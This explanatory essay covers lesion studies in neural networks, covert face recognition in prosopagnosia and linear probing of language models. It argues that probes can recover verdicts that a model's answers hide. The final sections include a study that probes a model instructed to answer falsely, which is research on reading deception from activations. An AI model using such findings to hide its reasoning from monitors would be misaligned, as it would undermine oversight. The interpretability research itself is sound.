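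Plaut concluded that a double dissociation had arisen in a network with "no separable components". This seems too strong for the average results, which depend on damaging two pathways separately. Plaut and Shallice say that their explanation assumes the brain has two such pathways in different places. His conclusion fits the variation within one site better, because damage to a single set of connections produces the opposite deficits.

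### When one unit acts as a module

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater instead attributed many of the double dissociations in artificial networks to the networks being too small. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they had asked how the effects of damage to small networks with two tasks would scale up. In 1995 they reported that in larger networks the apparent double dissociations became single ones.

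Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains why a network's size affects how well it withstands damage. Each unit adds up the signals it receives. Suppose an output unit gives the right answer if its total is above 2.2. In a small network, the total might be 4, from signals of 12, −9 and 1. Losing the first signal would change the total to −8 and make the answer wrong. In a larger network, the same total might come from 100 signals of 0.04. Losing any one of them would leave 3.96, and the answer would still be right.

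In a small network, a single unit can therefore act as a module for the few items that happen to depend on it. Removing different units may ruin different items, for reasons unrelated to the tasks. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 intermediate units that had learned the same mappings. With 30 units, many individual contributions were larger than the total they were part of, but with 100 units very few were. Avoiding the problem took tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task required.

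The single dissociation that remains in large networks arises because they learn items that follow a common pattern sooner than exceptions. This happens because the adjustments for similar items add up. In a reading network, further training on "dint" improves the pronunciation of "tint", training on "pint" makes it worse, and training on "comb" has little effect. Items learned early end up further from the point at which the answer would change, so it takes more damage to make them fail. This explains KT, a patient who read all regular words but only 47% of irregular ones, but not phonological dyslexia, as in WB, who read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

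Each intermediate and clean-up layer in Plaut's network had only ten units, so some of the variation between lesions at one site may well be due to the network's small size. The average difference between the two sites is harder to dismiss, since Plaut and Shallice averaged over 50 lesions, found similar results with another input network of a different design, and could explain the difference by the number of features. Bullinaria accepts this average difference and says that the only disagreement with Plaut here is whether to call the two damaged sites "modules".

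The philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere, but Coltheart's definition requires none of this. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word. The direct and clean-up pathways are modules if the word means any component that can fail separately, and the crossover then correctly reveals them. But the crossover is misleading if a module must serve only one kind of word, because the network has no modules for concrete and abstract words.

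### Common exceptions and rare regular words

Bullinaria also found a crossover in a large network without modules of either kind. It came from confounding two properties of words, regularity and frequency. Networks learn both regular and frequent items early, so an exception that occurs often enough can be learned sooner than a rare regular word and can survive more damage.

Bullinaria uses this to explain a result by Virginia Marchman, who in 1993 trained a network to form the past tense of verbs. Damaging the network impaired its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater had found. Bullinaria argues that frequency explains the difference, because the network was trained on irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones.

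To study the balance between the two properties, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 intermediate units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly affected the regular items and heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. On its own, this reversal could be an ordinary resource artefact. However, removing units and removing connections took effect at different rates. Bullinaria obtained a true crossover by comparing networks with different kinds of damage at carefully chosen severities.

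The rule that a single resource cannot produce a crossover assumes that we can rank the damaged systems by how much of the resource each has left. Removing units and removing connections weaken the same network in different ways, so there is no single ranking and the rule doesn't apply. A crossover may therefore reflect two kinds of damage to one system rather than damage to two systems.

Bullinaria needed careful tuning to get this result, and asks whether it could happen outside a simulation. Real languages have the necessary imbalance, because rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, leaving mostly common ones. A comparison of regular and irregular words therefore also compares rare and common ones unless the researcher matches them for frequency, and nobody can know exactly how often a particular patient has met each word.

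Recovery makes the comparison even harder. A damaged network that retrains on the original material tends to recover fastest on the items it first learned fastest. Bullinaria notes that this can turn a double dissociation into a single one, or a single into a double, and can even reverse the direction of one patient's deficit. Two systems may therefore differ only because they were tested at different stages of retraining.

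### A hundred simulated patients

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether Plaut's findings would hold in a network without intermediate or clean-up units. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 semantic units, which were all connected to one another. The network learned 60 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, and the concrete words again had more features.

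Malharin and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and stopped when each handled the two kinds of word about equally well. They made ten copies of each network, for 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at one of two sites. They scored each patient by the straight-line distance between the pattern on its semantic units and the correct pattern.

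When Malharin and colleagues removed connections between letters and meanings, most of the patients did worse with abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse with concrete words. The ten original networks were mixed together in the results, so the networks' starting points don't explain which patients had which deficit. When the researchers removed connections among the semantic units, almost all the patients did worse with concrete words. They suggest that these connections help keep concrete meanings distinct, since concrete words share many features with one another.

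Malharin and colleagues count the results at the first site as a double dissociation without modularity. Their criterion is "disproportionate impairment", so a patient may be bad at both kinds of word as long as one is worse. They require only that some patients do worse with one kind and others with the other. They set no minimum size for the difference and report no statistical test.

That is too lenient to support their conclusion. Even if damage affected both kinds of word equally on average, random variation would leave some of the 100 patients slightly worse with abstract words and others slightly worse with concrete ones. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route are just the two tails of a bell curve. The small number of abstract words adds to the variation, because an average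 over 20 words is less stable than one over 60. Malharin and colleagues could have applied Crawford and Garthwaite's stricter criteria, with undamaged networks in place of healthy people, and checked for a clear crossover.

The scoring can also make concrete words seem worse only because they have more features to lose. If damage turned every semantic unit off, the distance from the correct pattern would be the square root of the number of features the word should have. With the averages from Plaut and Shallice's words, that is about 4.3 for a concrete word and 2.2 for an abstract one. This bias may explain part of the concrete deficit after damage to the semantic connections, but it cannot explain the usual abstract deficit after damage to the letter connections, which is in the opposite direction. It would be fairer to score whether the damaged pattern is still closer to the correct word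 than to any other.

The difference between the sites is more useful, and on average it goes in the same direction as in Plaut's network. It suggests that even in a very simple network, the connections can partly specialise. Some individual patients had opposite deficits after damage at the first site, which is consistent with Plaut's observation but doesn't show that the opposite deficits were large or reliable.

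### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even the people who build trained networks only partly understand them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, instead studied a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The 6502's transistors form logic gates, the gates form circuits such as adders, and these circuits carry out a program's instructions one after another.

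Jonas and Kording simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They damaged one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture on the screen. Damage to 1,560 of the transistors stopped all three games, damage to 200 stopped two, and damage to 186 stopped only one. Damage to the rest, about 1,565, stopped none.

If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a perfect double dissociation. Each game either starts or doesn't, so task difficulty and random error in the scores aren't an issue. But no transistor is specialised for a game. They all belong to simple circuits that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the pattern that there is, in Jonas and Kording's words, "a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor".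 Presumably a fault stops only one game when that game's start-up program needs an operation that the others don't, or uses the same operation on different numbers.

Teuber's two questions help locate the mistake. The damage shows that the game depends on that transistor, at least to start up. It doesn't show full localization, because the game also depends on at least 1,560 other transistors. It doesn't support dedication either, because the test covered only three of the many programs the chip can run. Jonas and Kording think the results are unlikely to carry over to other games.

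The chip is also an extreme example of the problem Bullinaria and Chater found in small networks, because losing a single part can change the whole outcome. The brain and large networks usually have more redundancy, so damage to one small part is less likely to produce such a clean dissociation. But redundancy doesn't make it any easier to infer a part's function from the task that fails.

Jonas and Kording describe their lesions as removing transistors, but they forced each one to stay on. This can send a wrong signal to the rest of the chip, which would violate subtractivity. Removing a transistor or fixing it in the off state might have produced different lists. The test was also crude, because it counted a game as working if it drew its first picture, even if it would have failed a moment later.

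Correlations misled as well as lesions. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. For a small number of transistors the two were strongly related, much as some brain cells respond to particular sights. They examined five of these transistors and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game. Probes of language models can likewise find a strong relationship between a property and a component that isn't directly involved in producing it.

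Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the brain isn't a processor and advise caution about generalising from one to the other. The chip's designers built it from clearly separate parts, and *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford, notes that we don't know whether the brain has a similar hierarchy of modules. If it doesn't, the brain could be harder to understand than the chip, so this difference is no reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to work on the brain.

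Others have used the result to argue for a change of method. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) calls it "sobering" that intervening on the processor could not explain how it worked, and questions whether examining the hardware is the best way to discover the processes behind behaviour. Jones and Kording (2019) argue that many neuroscientists want to know how neurons take part in the causal chain from stimulus to response, and speak as if their results showed this, but that most of their tools cannot measure it.

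Lesions might still be useful if they were larger or the tasks were better. Jonas and Kording think that destroying a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate some functions, although they would not call that an understanding of the system. They also suggest controlling which program the processor runs. Starting a game uses many operations at once, so it is hard to tell from a failure which operation was lost. If the chip only repeated one calculation, a lesion that stopped that calculation would be much easier to interpret.

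## Patients who recognise faces only in indirect tests

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, but often still know the same people by voice or name. In the 1980s, researchers found that some patients who had become prosopagnosic after brain damage still reacted differently to faces they had once known than to unfamiliar ones, though they reported no sense of familiarity. Neuropsychologists call this covert recognition, as opposed to overt recognition, in which a person can say whose face it is. It is the closest human precedent for a language model that gives wrong answers while a probe can still recover the right ones from its activations.

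### The indirect tests

Martha Farah, in *Visual Agnosia* (2004), reviews the main tests of covert recognition. In the relearning test, patients learn to pair photographs of famous people with names. Some need fewer attempts to learn true pairs than false ones, such as Robert Redford's face with the name "Harrison Ford". Edward De Haan, Andrew Young and Freda Newcombe found this advantage even for faces that their patient had failed to identify beforehand.

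The same researchers timed how quickly a patient matched two faces. Like healthy people, he was faster when he used to know the faces, yet he could not name any of them. In a third test, he sorted printed names into actors and politicians while ignoring a face on the screen. He slowed down, as healthy people do, when the face belonged to a different category from the name, although he was very poor at sorting the faces themselves.

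Other researchers measured skin conductance, which rises slightly with sweating. In some patients it distinguished familiar faces from unfamiliar ones.

### Intact but cut off

The oldest explanation is that these patients have an intact system for recognising faces, but its results no longer reach awareness. De Haan, Bauer and Greve drew this as a diagram in 1992, with a lesion on the path between a face-processing module and a conscious awareness system. Tranel and Damasio had proposed in 1988 that a face still activates its visual representation normally, but that this representation can't activate the person's name, voice or emotional associations in other parts of the brain. Bauer suggested in 1984 that there are two face systems, and the surviving one produces emotional responses without awareness.

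These accounts are attractive because the patients' results in the indirect tests resemble those of healthy people. If seeing an actor's face slows a patient in sorting a politician's name, as it does healthy people, it is natural to assume that the patient's visual system has recognised the actor and that the fault comes later.

*Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2023) describes an observation that counts against a complete cut. In 1990, Sergent and Poncet showed eight faces at once to a patient called PV, who could not name any of them. When they told her that all eight people had the same profession, PV said that they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details of the eighth. These were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. She then named all eight people in a set of actors, but nobody in a set of singers or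 a set of television personalities. When she later saw the faces one at a time, she recognised none.

PV recalled seven names after a hint about professions, which should not have happened if nothing could pass from her face system to awareness. A weakened path between the two could still explain her recall, so her case rules out only a complete disconnection.

### A damaged network that passes the same tests

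Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, proposed instead that the visual system for recognising faces is itself damaged. They argued that what remains of it is enough for the indirect tests but not for overt recognition.

To test the idea, Farah and colleagues built a network with separate groups of units for faces, facts about people and names. Each person was represented by a pattern of activity in each group. Training adjusted the connection weights until a face pattern called up the right facts and name, and a name pattern called up the right facts and face. The researchers then damaged only the visual part of the network.

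With enough damage, the network was poor at naming faces and at sorting them by occupation, in some cases no better than chance. But it still showed covert recognition in three tasks:

- It relearned true pairs of faces and names faster than new, false pairs.
- Its face units settled into a stable pattern faster for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones.
- Faces still helped or hindered its judgements about names.

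The explanation lies in the weights that survive the damage. A network that never learned a set of faces has weights that are random with respect to them. A network that learned the faces and was then damaged may be just as unable to name anyone, but it still has some of the weights it needs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 16 connections link a face to the right name, each connection adds 1 to the name's activation, and a person can say the name once its activation reaches 10. An injury destroys 10 of the connections, leaving 6. Each lesson adds 1 to the activation, and looking at a printed name adds 1 every 50 milliseconds.

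| Task | Right name for the face | Wrong name for the face |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the face alone | 6, too little to say the name | 0 |
| Lessons needed to learn the pair | 4 | 10 |
| Time to read the printed name with the face in view | 200 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |

The patient can't name the face, but learns its true name in fewer than half as many lessons as a false one, and reads the true name faster when the face is shown. This pattern appears when the injury destroys 7 to 15 of the 16 connections. With less damage, the patient can still name the face, and if all 16 are destroyed, nothing is left to help relearning. Farah calls this range a "window of damage".

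Overt and covert tests therefore make unequal demands on one system, and the difference in performance between them can be a resource artefact. Good performance on a sensitive test does not show that the system behind it is undamaged, or that the fault is downstream. In this network, the fault was in the visual part, where processing begins, and the units for facts and names were undamaged.

An experiment with healthy people provides some support for this reading of the relearning test. In *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia* (1992), Wallace and Farah taught people to pair faces with names and let them forget the pairs over six months. Like the patients, they relearned the old pairs more easily. Their memories were presumably no longer intact, so the experiment shows that an advantage in relearning doesn't require intact knowledge,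 although forgetting may weaken memories in a different way from brain damage.

### The locality assumption

In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) later criticised the assumption that the undamaged components of the mind keep working as they did before the injury. She called this assumption locality, and many inferences from brain damage rely on it. Locality is stricter than subtractivity, which excludes new components but allows the old ones to behave differently.

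The face network shows how locality can fail. Its semantic units, which represent facts about people, have lost none of their own connections. But they now receive a weaker and less accurate pattern from the face units, so they settle into different states and send different signals back. A researcher who assumed locality might wrongly conclude from the poor sorting by occupation that the network had lost its knowledge of occupations, or that something had cut the path to it.

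Locality holds if the components are single units, because each undamaged unit in the network still follows its old rule for turning input into activity. But it fails if the components are the larger groups that neuropsychologists draw as boxes in their diagrams, because what one group does depends on continual exchange with the others.

Farah proposed that researchers keep using brain damage to study the normal mind, by building models whose parts interact, damaging them and comparing the results with patients. In *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), one of the replies published with her article, Burton and Bruce agreed that the assumption was doubtful but objected on two points.

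First, they denied that giving up locality requires distributed representations, in which each person is a pattern across many units. A network can have a single unit for each known face and still violate locality if its units excite and inhibit one another. Second, they argued that many cognitive neuropsychologists already shared Farah's doubts and had stopped relying on the locality assumption. If so, her criticism applies to particular inferences, such as the one from covert recognition to an intact face system, not to the whole field.

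### Several possible places for the fault

In *Understanding covert recognition* (1991), Burton, Young and colleagues described a model in which each known face has its own recognition unit, which responds to any recognisable photograph of that face. This face unit activates a person unit, which stands for the person however they are identified. A face counts as familiar when the person unit's activation passes a threshold. By changing only the connections between the face units and the person units, they reproduced the priming and interference found in PH, a man who could not overtly recognise the people he knew.

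Both models explain covert recognition by a signal that is too weak for overt recognition. The damage is in the visual system in the 1993 network, but in Burton's model it comes after a face unit has responded normally. We can't tell from the three indirect tests which model is right, since damage in either place can produce covert recognition.

A patient called Emma suggests another place where the failure could arise. She had a degenerative disease that was destroying her knowledge about people, so she could not retrieve it from their faces, voices or names. When Sperber and Spinnler first tested her, she showed no overt recognition of faces but still learned their true names more easily than false ones. This advantage disappeared as the disease progressed, as one would expect if the damage had at first been severe enough to abolish overt recognition but not the advantage.

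In *Simulating face recognition* (1999), Young and Burton reported that the 1993 network could simulate only the data it was built to simulate, while their own model could usually simulate results beyond its original scope. They were judging a rival, but it was fair to compare the models on new data, because a model built to fit three results deserves little credit for fitting them. O'Reilly and Farah replied the same year by simulating several more covert tasks with the same basic network. In *Simulation and explanation*, Burton and Young answered that the two groups still disagreed about what needed modelling, whether distributed representations mattered, and how to explain cases like PV's.

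Neither model explains well the results of a simpler test, in which the patient sees a familiar and an unfamiliar face side by side and is asked to choose the familiar one. Researchers had generally reported that patients without overt recognition failed this test. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition*, collected the scores of ten such patients and found that nine scored above 50%, with an average of 55.5%. A patient's percentage of correct choices is equivalent to a probe's AUC.

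The evidence that the patients did better than chance is weak. The result is significant in the one-sided test that Stone and Valentine used, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, and one patient scored 75% while most of the others were close to 50%. The evidence that they were at chance is no stronger. Patient FE chose correctly on 10 of 16 trials, or 62.5%, which counted as a failure. Beating chance at the usual 5% level requires at least 12 correct answers out of 16, and someone whose true rate was 62.5% would achieve that in only about 22% of tests.

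Even a small ability to choose the familiar face is hard to explain with either model. In the 1993 network, settling speed was supposed to signal familiarity, but Stone and Valentine point out that at some levels of damage the network settled about equally fast for familiar and unfamiliar faces while still showing other covert effects. In Burton's model, activation below the threshold cannot influence the decision.

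The wording of the question may also matter. Greve and Bauer showed a patient pairs of unfamiliar faces, after the patient had studied one face in each pair. The patient picked the studied face 53% of the time when asked which one they had studied, but about 70% of the time when asked which one they preferred. The first result alone would have suggested that the patient had almost no memory of the faces.

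### Evidence from brain responses and new patients

Brain recordings might show directly whether the visual stage is intact. Bobes and colleagues recorded FE's electrical brain responses to pairs of photographs showing unfamiliar people with different expressions. FE was poor at saying whether two photographs showed the same person, but FE's brain responses differed between matching and non-matching pairs as early as healthy people's did. The researchers took this as evidence of normal early perception, which would contradict the 1993 account.

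Stone and Valentine give reasons for doubt. The N170, an early brain response to faces, was larger in FE than in the healthy group, so FE's early perception may not have been normal. The second photograph also followed the first immediately, so a brief visual memory might have been enough to tell them apart. In an earlier study that required FE to use long-term memory for faces, Bobes and colleagues concluded that FE's stored records of faces were impaired.

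*Face Recognition Deficits in a Patient With Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) describes another patient, MCG, who had a clear visual problem. Her N170 lacked the usual difference between upright and upside-down faces, a sign that she had trouble encoding the structure of a face. But her N400, a later response associated with matching a face to knowledge about the person, varied in a way that suggested covert recognition. Farah and colleagues would expect this combination of impaired perception and covert recognition, although the evidence comes from one patient with a disease that affects much more than vision.

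*Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* (2013) used brain scans to test whether the face-selective areas of three patients were sensitive to changes of identity. The researchers aimed only to find out whether any sensitivity remained, not to compare it with that of healthy people, so a positive result could come from either a damaged system or an intact one. Researchers did make this comparison for Herschel, a British man who became prosopagnosic after two strokes in 2008. His main face areas still responded to faces, but more weakly than those of people his age.

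Pitcher and colleagues showed Herschel six photographs of each of several famous people, first one at a time and then all together. On four occasions over two sessions, he failed to recognise a person from any single photograph but identified them from all six. Pitcher and colleagues suggest that each photograph adds some activation to a damaged system until the total is enough for recognition.

A set of six photographs also gives the patient six chances to recognise the person from a single one. If Herschel had an independent 15% chance with each photograph, he would recognise at least one about 62% of the time without combining information from different photographs. He also learned during the test that all six showed the same person. His recognition was also unstable. He recognised Margaret Thatcher from five photographs shown singly in the first session, but from only one at the start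 of the second. A damaged face system explains this more easily than an intact one that is completely disconnected.

Some people have had prosopagnosia all their lives without any known brain injury, and face recognition may fail at different stages in different people. Medical Xpress (2012) reports a study by Brad Duchaine in which about half of the participants had a distinct brain response to famous faces after 250 milliseconds but not after 600. Duchaine inferred that they recognised the faces unconsciously and then lost the information, while in the others recognition had failed by the earlier stage. But an early difference between responses to famous and unknown faces shows only that some information was there, and it may still have been weaker than normal.

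Skin conductance provides the best evidence against explaining every covert measure by one system. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* describes four patients with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin conductance did not distinguish those faces from unfamiliar ones. Some prosopagnosic patients show the opposite pattern, so overt recognition and skin conductance cannot depend on exactly the same resource.

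Conscious recognition and the skin conductance response could still depend on the same face system. The frontal patients may have lost the emotional response that normally follows recognition, while the prosopagnosic patients may have a damaged face system that can still trigger it. Bauer's second face system, with its own path to emotion, would explain the results equally well. The simulations by Farah and colleagues do not help decide between these explanations, because their three tasks did not include skin conductance.

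## A model that always answers yes while its verdict can be read inside

Covert recognition is hard to explain partly because researchers cannot trace a face from a patient's visual system to the patient's answer. In a language model, they can read every number computed between the question and the answer. For *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Gnaneswar Villuri, Hashmath Shaik and Alex Doboli examined the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered YES every time. A probe trained on its activations still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

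### The task and its controls

Villuri and colleagues used 30 logical structures, each a proof of 8 to 16 steps, with 20 versions of each on different topics. For each of these 600 arguments, the model judged the true conclusion and a false one, called a foil. It had to answer with only YES or NO.

Each foil differed from the true conclusion by a single change in meaning. In 527 foils, the change made a positive claim negative or a negative claim positive. Others swapped two things. For example, an application that builds and a module that passes its tests became a module that builds and an application that passes its tests. Because a language model wrote these foils and might have left traces that a probe could detect, the researchers made 503 more with fixed rules. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too.

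The order of the two options made no difference. Negating the question reversed the right answers, but the model still mostly answered YES, and its accuracy fell to 38%. Of its 40 NO answers, 32 were for foils, where NO was now wrong.

The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 30. They chose the layer without looking at the test structure. The probe scored at least 0.90 on every structure, so it had not merely memorised particular proofs. A comparison of the words in the premises and the conclusion scored only 0.76. Probes on the first few layers scored no more than 0.60, which suggests that the network computes the signal rather than simply copying it from the wording.

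Much of the signal is still not about logic. A probe reached 0.82 even when the researchers removed the premises, so that nothing could follow from them. This may be because a negated sentence can sound less plausible than the original. The best evidence that the model checks the conclusion against the premises is good, but it comes from only 46 foils, a small part of the test. These foils kept the same words but swapped the roles of the things mentioned, and the probe scored 0.92 on them with the premises and 0.59 without.

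### A threshold in the wrong place

To find where the verdict disappears, the researchers looked at the logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A positive margin favours YES. The margin had an AUC of 0.887, so true conclusions usually had higher margins than foils. But all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model judges four true and four false conclusions, and we then subtract 2.9 from every margin.

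| | Original margins | After subtracting 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusions | 3.5, 3.3, 3.1, 2.7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 |
| False conclusions | 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 2.3 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.4, −0.6 |
| Pairs with the true one higher | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Correct answers | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The subtraction keeps the margins in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.875. But it moves the margins of most false conclusions below zero, which raises accuracy from 50% to 75%.

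The same correction works on the real model. Villuri and colleagues fitted one threshold to 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, again holding out each of the 30 in turn. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Because they knew that half of the conclusions were true, they could also set the threshold at the median margin, which gave 81% without labelled examples.

No other threshold could do much better. The average margins for true and false conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both sets of margins follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 80.5% correctly. The remaining errors come from the overlap between the curves, which moving the threshold cannot remove.

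This identifies the faulty step but not the part of the network responsible. The margin is a weighted sum of the final activations, so any earlier layer that adds a constant push towards YES could create the offset. The researchers did not look for the source of the push or try to remove it inside the model. They found the offset, at 2.6 standard deviations, before the developers trained the model to follow instructions and please its users, so that training did not create it.

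### What moves the threshold

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. Accuracy rose to about 82%, while the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The items' order changed somewhat (the rank correlation between margins before and after was 0.79), so the examples did a little more than subtract a constant. But someone who saw only the jump in accuracy might think the examples had taught the model to reason.

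Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised accuracy further, to 90%. This is better than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, but close to the probe's 89.8%. The reasoning may have brought out information already in the activations, or the model may have worked out the answer afresh.

To check whether this was specific to one prompt, the researchers tried three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options on each of five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, larger offsets went with lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). The AUC of the margin varied much less than accuracy did. A threshold fitted to one phrasing worked poorly on another if the offsets differed, so the threshold has to be refitted for each prompt.

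The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not. With one order of the options, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model in the same series had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every foil above nearly every true conclusion. The model distinguished the two but attached its verdicts to the wrong letters, and changing the threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking.

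The 8-billion-parameter model had a different problem. Its margins ranked the conclusions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, and it was right 94.3% of the time when forced to choose between YES and NO. When it could write freely, its accuracy fell to 84.8%, below the 93.2% of the 4-billion-parameter model. The drop came from missing verdicts rather than from the threshold. The model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 answers, and the scoring counted these as errors. It got 93.7% of the rest right.

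Failures like this are easy to mistake for a lack of ability. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes five cases where its own experiments scored a model at or near chance even though the model was answering correctly. In one, the scorer looked for the wrong form of the answer word. In another, a model returned nothing in all ten attempts because it had used its entire eight-token limit on reasoning.

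### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about the truth. They try to tell these reasons apart by comparing the AUC of the margin with that of a probe.

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different threshold |
| Misalignment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
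| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

In miscalibration, the output scores rank the answers well but the threshold is in the wrong place. In misalignment, the activations separate true from false along a direction that the output scores do not reflect. In absence, a linear probe finds no information beyond what the output scores contain.

Qwen3-0.6B's failure is mostly miscalibration, with some misalignment. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, and a better threshold cannot close that gap. The gap shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. It could still matter for individual answers, since a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 items that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

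To check that the method does not find hidden verdicts everywhere, the researchers built a second task. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe that saw only the statement scored exactly 0.50. On paths of four to six moves, the small model's margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, close to what an absent verdict would give. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The model again answered YES throughout. The result on the shorter paths looks more like partial misalignment, because the margin barely ranks true statements above false ones and the gap to the probe is larger than in the logic task. The paper instead describes it as a small-scale version of the logic result.

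Other models show both kinds of failure. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose to a poor decision rule and how much they lose because the output scores miss information in the activations. On the same set of emotional speech recordings, Qwen2-Audio lost about 20 points to its decision rule and 6 to missed information, while Phi-4-MM lost about 8 and 37. A bias can also favour one answer when there are more than two options. *RepProbe* (2026) tested video models on counting repeated actions. A probe recovered the count far better than the models reported it, and one model's output settled on "fifteen".

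Misalignment between a model's activations and its output weights is easiest to see early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) took activations from a model early in training and converted them into predictions with the output weights from later in the same run. The later weights predicted the next word better than the model's own, so the activations already held information that its output weights could not yet use.

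The reversed letters fit none of the three regimes, because the margin was highly informative but pointed the wrong way. The regimes also describe a model's response to one particular prompt. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked YES-or-NO questions about cause and effect. Probes recovered the answer that the story supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models gave it only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The gap did not close as model size increased from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

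Adjusting the output scores barely helped, which points to misalignment. But when the researchers asked one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, one from the first event to the second and the other from the second to the first, its accuracy rose from 26% to 99%. This change did not require access to the activations. A different question can lead a model to use information that it does not use for the original one, even when that information is misaligned.

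### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe learns its own weights from labelled examples, and the model's later layers may not combine the activations in the same way. The probe may pick up a by-product that doesn't affect the model's answer, just as the activity of some of the microprocessor's transistors tracked the screen's brightness without controlling it.

Some controls test only what the probe has learned. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on the same words with random labels. If the second probe does as well as the first, the original score is weak evidence about the model. If it does much worse, the activations probably carry the property, but the model may not use it.

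To test whether the model uses the direction a probe found, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. The researcher can remove that direction, push the activations along it, or replace them with activations from another input.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what affects the answer. They told the model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and trained a probe on its activations. They then split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how much weight the probe gave them and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe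 changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

The contrast is less sharp than the largest figure suggests. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The larger effect of the shared features is also unsurprising, since the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the output. The more useful result is that a feature can be important to a probe but have little effect on the answer. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more honest. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

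*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) describes a clearer case of unused information. Models that compare pictures often failed to report that two abstract squiggles were exact copies, although a probe could detect the match. Recalibrating the output still left a gap of 15 to 25 percentage points in nearly all the models. Strengthening the signal found by the probe at a single layer did not change the answers. That signal was not affecting the output, though the model might still use the information at another layer or in another form.

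Ding and Zhang compared the model's output on pairs of questions that swapped cause and effect. Removing the probed direction erased 96% of the difference, which suggests that the direction matters to the output. But moving the activations along it did not reliably correct wrong answers. Replacing the whole late-layer state with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the replacement state might already contain the answer to the common-sense question.

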